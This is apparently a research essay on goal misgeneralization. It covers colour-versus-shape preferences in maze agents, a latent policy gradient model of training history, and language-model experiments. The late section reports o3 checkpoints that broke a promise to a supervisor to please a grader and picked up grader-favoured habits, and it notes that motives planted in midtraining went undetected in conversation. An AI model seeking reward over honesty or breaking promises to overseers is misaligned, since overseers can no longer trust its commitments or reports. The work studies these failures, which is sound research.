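Machine learning researchers already called the general problem underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They identify this as a key reason models behave unexpectedly badly in real use. For example, retraining a model with a different random seed can change how it performs under new conditions without changing its test score.

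Langosco and colleagues applied the idea to goals. They expect learned proxies to use features that the network's inductive bias favours, or to yield reward more often than the intended goal does. This is plausible, but we can predict little from it until we know which features a given network favours.

### Colour or shape

The yellow line experiment shows how hard it is to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in each maze, so location could not serve as a proxy. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Each new object keeps one feature of the old target and loses the other, so the description of the shift favours neither colour nor shape.

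Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found that a preference for colour was too simple an explanation for such networks' behaviour. In the original set-up, the agent receives a shrunken image of the maze, in which lines were invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference, simplified the maze and trained 100 agents with different random seeds. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several competent agents had no preference.

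Then they swapped the red line for a green one. Now many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. Only an agent that relies on the green grid can treat a green line as its target. With plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour therefore came from which grid the agent happened to rely on.

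The random seed alone can also produce rare exceptions. Among 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. All 512 had the same distributions of training and test levels, so a model of the shift can't distinguish that agent from the others.

Brown and Young found that shape usually outweighed colour. Their agents used a different network, and their objects were red, blue and green, so no two colours shared a channel as yellow and red do. Either difference might explain the contrast. Even within their experiment, the preference varied with the object. An agent that had learned to find red crosses went mainly for crosses, but one that had learned to find red diamonds went mainly for red things. We can't predict such cases from the rule that networks prefer the simpler feature unless we measure simplicity for a particular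 network and particular images.

### Goals with a history

Brown and Young tried to predict these preferences from an agent's whole training history. Their agents moved through random 8-by-8 mazes, earning 1 for reaching the right object and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents each learned to find one object, which had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, adding 96 agents for a total of 108. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

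The tests covered all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on as a goal. Each agent met each pair in 100 mazes. To check whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave every object an Elo score, the kind used to rate chess players from their game results. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, and were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

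Goals learned early in training persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue things and diamonds at the end, though the second stage rewarded neither. Early goals also interfered with learning later ones. When an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, the second stage mostly strengthened its preference for red, and it came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. When two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably.

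Two agents can therefore choose differently when faced with the same new objects because of a training stage that ended millions of steps earlier, even if both finished training on the same task and earned high reward on it.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting such choices replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. These are the latent variables, w. The method simulates how training would change them:

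1. It lists an object's features in a vector φ, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others.
2. It gives the object a value v = φ · Sw. The matrix S determines how easily the network learns each feature and how far learning one feature affects another.
3. It converts values into choices. Offered objects a and b, the agent picks a with probability e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
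4. It simulates each training stage by repeatedly adjusting w to make the agent more likely to reach the rewarded object. With no other object present, each step adds (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ to w, where p = e^v / (1 + e^v) is the chance of reaching the object. The constant τ sets how far training goes, since learning stops when v = 1/τ.
5. The next stage starts from the w that the last one left behind.

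To illustrate the update, suppose S affects each feature separately, with a strength of 2 for "cross" and 1 for everything else. Suppose also that τ is 0.5, all the latent variables start at zero, and training uses a red cross.

At first v = 0 and p = 0.5, so the common factor is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The latent variable for red rises by 0.25 and the one for cross by 0.5. Multiplying by S again gives the features' values, 0.25 for red and 1 for cross. Cross gains four times as much as red because its strength counts twice, once in learning and once in choosing. The red cross now has a value of 1.25, and the common factor for the next step is only 0.065. Training ends when the red cross has a value of 2, with 0.4 from red and 1.6 from cross.

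Another agent trains first on red diamonds and finishes that stage with red and diamond worth 1 each. When it starts training on red crosses, the red cross is already worth 1, so only 1 more remains to be learned, and red gains 0.2 of it. The table compares the two agents when they choose between a blue cross and a red ring.

| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of red cross | Picks blue cross | Picks red ring |
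|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 67% | 20% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 34% | 51% |

Both agents value the trained object equally, and the shift is the same for both, but their preferences are reversed.

In the actual method, Brown and Young fit S, τ and the starting value of w to observed choices, using 57 parameters for all agents together. For this fit they added 190 pipelines, most of which included a distractor object in training, for a total of 298 agents. The fitted strengths (the diagonal of SSᵀ) are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. This order matches the earlier observation that crosses outweighed red and red outweighed diamonds.

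The method was fitted to some pipelines and tested on others to measure how well it predicts unseen ones. The table gives the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better.

| Method | Random quarter held out | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
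| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method's error is 58% lower than that of the equal-chance guess on held-out pipelines, and 51% lower on two-stage pipelines when it has seen only one-stage ones. Accuracy drops a lot when the method ignores the first stage, but only a little when it ignores the order of the stages. Overall, then, what an agent trained on mattered more than the order in which it trained.

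These are good results for so few numbers, but they come from one kind of network in one kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and the outliers in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that another seed could occasionally behave quite differently. The method also had to learn S from how other agents behaved outside training, so its predictions rely on the observed behavior of similar learners, not on training data alone.

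### Two motives that fit the same examples

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can give a model a leaning and then train it on data that fit two motives equally well. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk's motive could be to pick the cheapest crews. It could also be to follow a charter that never mentions cost and ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest runs this year.

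Some copies of a model were first trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, and others on documents about clerks who maximize profit. All copies were then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested on cases where the motives conflicted. With GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, the copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while the copy trained on the profit documents chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time.

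Both copies had the same last stage of training and the same tests, so only the documents they were trained on earlier can explain the difference. A much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, showed no effect from the documents at any dose. The effect also depended on the training method. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, training on documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control when the model then learned an ambiguous task by imitating examples. The difference was 8 points when it learned the same task by reinforcement, without written reasoning.

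### When the goals don't quite agree

The argument began with two goals that agree throughout training, and a critic can fairly object that this seldom happens. In the running example, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. Even one level that distinguishes the goals makes the data favour one of them, and designers might hope that with enough training the agent will learn that goal.

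Baines and colleagues provide strong support for the objection. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the rival motive. Charter-following in the charter model fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the profit model fell from 92% to 46%. These few dozen pages of examples had more influence than about 190 million tokens of earlier training text.

But a share that is decisive for one learner can be too small for another, such as the agents in the original corner maze, which needed about 10%. The number of conflicting cases in training is a fact about the data, whereas the number required depends on the learner as well. Imperfect agreement therefore changes what the second model has to calculate, without making it unnecessary. (The comparison is loose, since an example that displays the right choice teaches more than a reward the agent has to stumble upon.)

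If the designers wanted the model to follow the charter, those 164 examples were mistakes, and few companies could promise that less than 2% of their training data point towards the wrong goal. Talking to the model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the altered charter model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the unaltered one.

Some proxies also agree with the intended goal perfectly, and more varied training can't separate the two. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a language model's answers. A model whose goal is a high score behaves exactly like one whose goal is to do the task well, as long as the grader rewards good work. New training tasks don't help, because the grader scores those too.

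Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The documents need to describe both parties because a model that read only about the grader might infer that everyone else wants the same thing. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but was tempted to use it.

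They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both checkpoints had the same documents and task, but the gap grew from 16 points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. On 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint was also more inclined to adopt trivial habits it believed the grader liked, such as a style of quotation marks. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. More training had moved the model towards one of two goals that would often have earned the same reward.

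Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on whether the graders in that run sometimes rewarded cheating. If they did, the feedback itself favoured the proxy. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some feature of the documents biased the models towards one party.

### What a joint model would contain

A joint model would combine the two kinds of information. In its simplest form, the expected return on R after the shift is

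the sum over goals g of P(g | training, learner) · V(g, later levels),

where V is the average return on R that an agent pursuing g would get. Models of the shift help to calculate V. The model of the learner supplies P.

In the maze, suppose training produces a corner mouse with probability c and a cheese mouse otherwise. The expected return is 1 − 0.01c in training and 1 − 0.90c afterward. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the training return from 0.999 to 0.991, which few people would notice, but lowers the later return from 0.91 to 0.19.

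To calculate c, the model would need an initial bias and a rule for how evidence changes it. Suppose the log odds in favour of the corner start at b and fall by k with each distinguishing level. If b = 5 and k = 0.05, the odds become even after 100 such levels. That takes 10,000 training levels if 1% are distinguishing and a million if 0.01% are. If none are, the odds never become even.

This rule is too optimistic, because we shouldn't expect k to stay constant. In latent policy gradients, a feature that already earns the reward weakens the learning signal for other features, as red did for cross. A mouse that succeeds in 99% of levels by going to the corner may likewise get little signal to go to the cheese. That would fit the limited benefit of longer training in the dish maze.

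A full version would need several more parts. It should include candidate goals that place value on many features at once, like those of Brown and Young's agents. It should also include how the designers encode the world for the network, since choosing red or green grids can decide the outcome. It also needs the order and method of the training stages, the spread of results across random seeds, and the set of policies the agent can carry out, because a mouse that learns to open jars can change its behaviour without changing its goal. Finally, it has to assign some probability to agents that stop pursuing anything competently, such as the stuck mouse.

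Latent policy gradients already answer a small part of this question, for agents that choose between coloured shapes. The mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues has a rule for updating the weight on each policy, but someone has to supply the policies and their starting weights.

Measuring the leaning is the hardest practical step. Researchers can observe it only in levels where the goals diverge, and designers who have such levels can usually just train on them. The second model is therefore worth building for proxies that designers haven't thought of or can't separate by training. For unknown proxies, it works only if leanings measured on known ones carry over. Brown and Young's success in predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents is encouraging, but both involved the same colours and shapes, so it doesn't show that leanings carry over to new ones.
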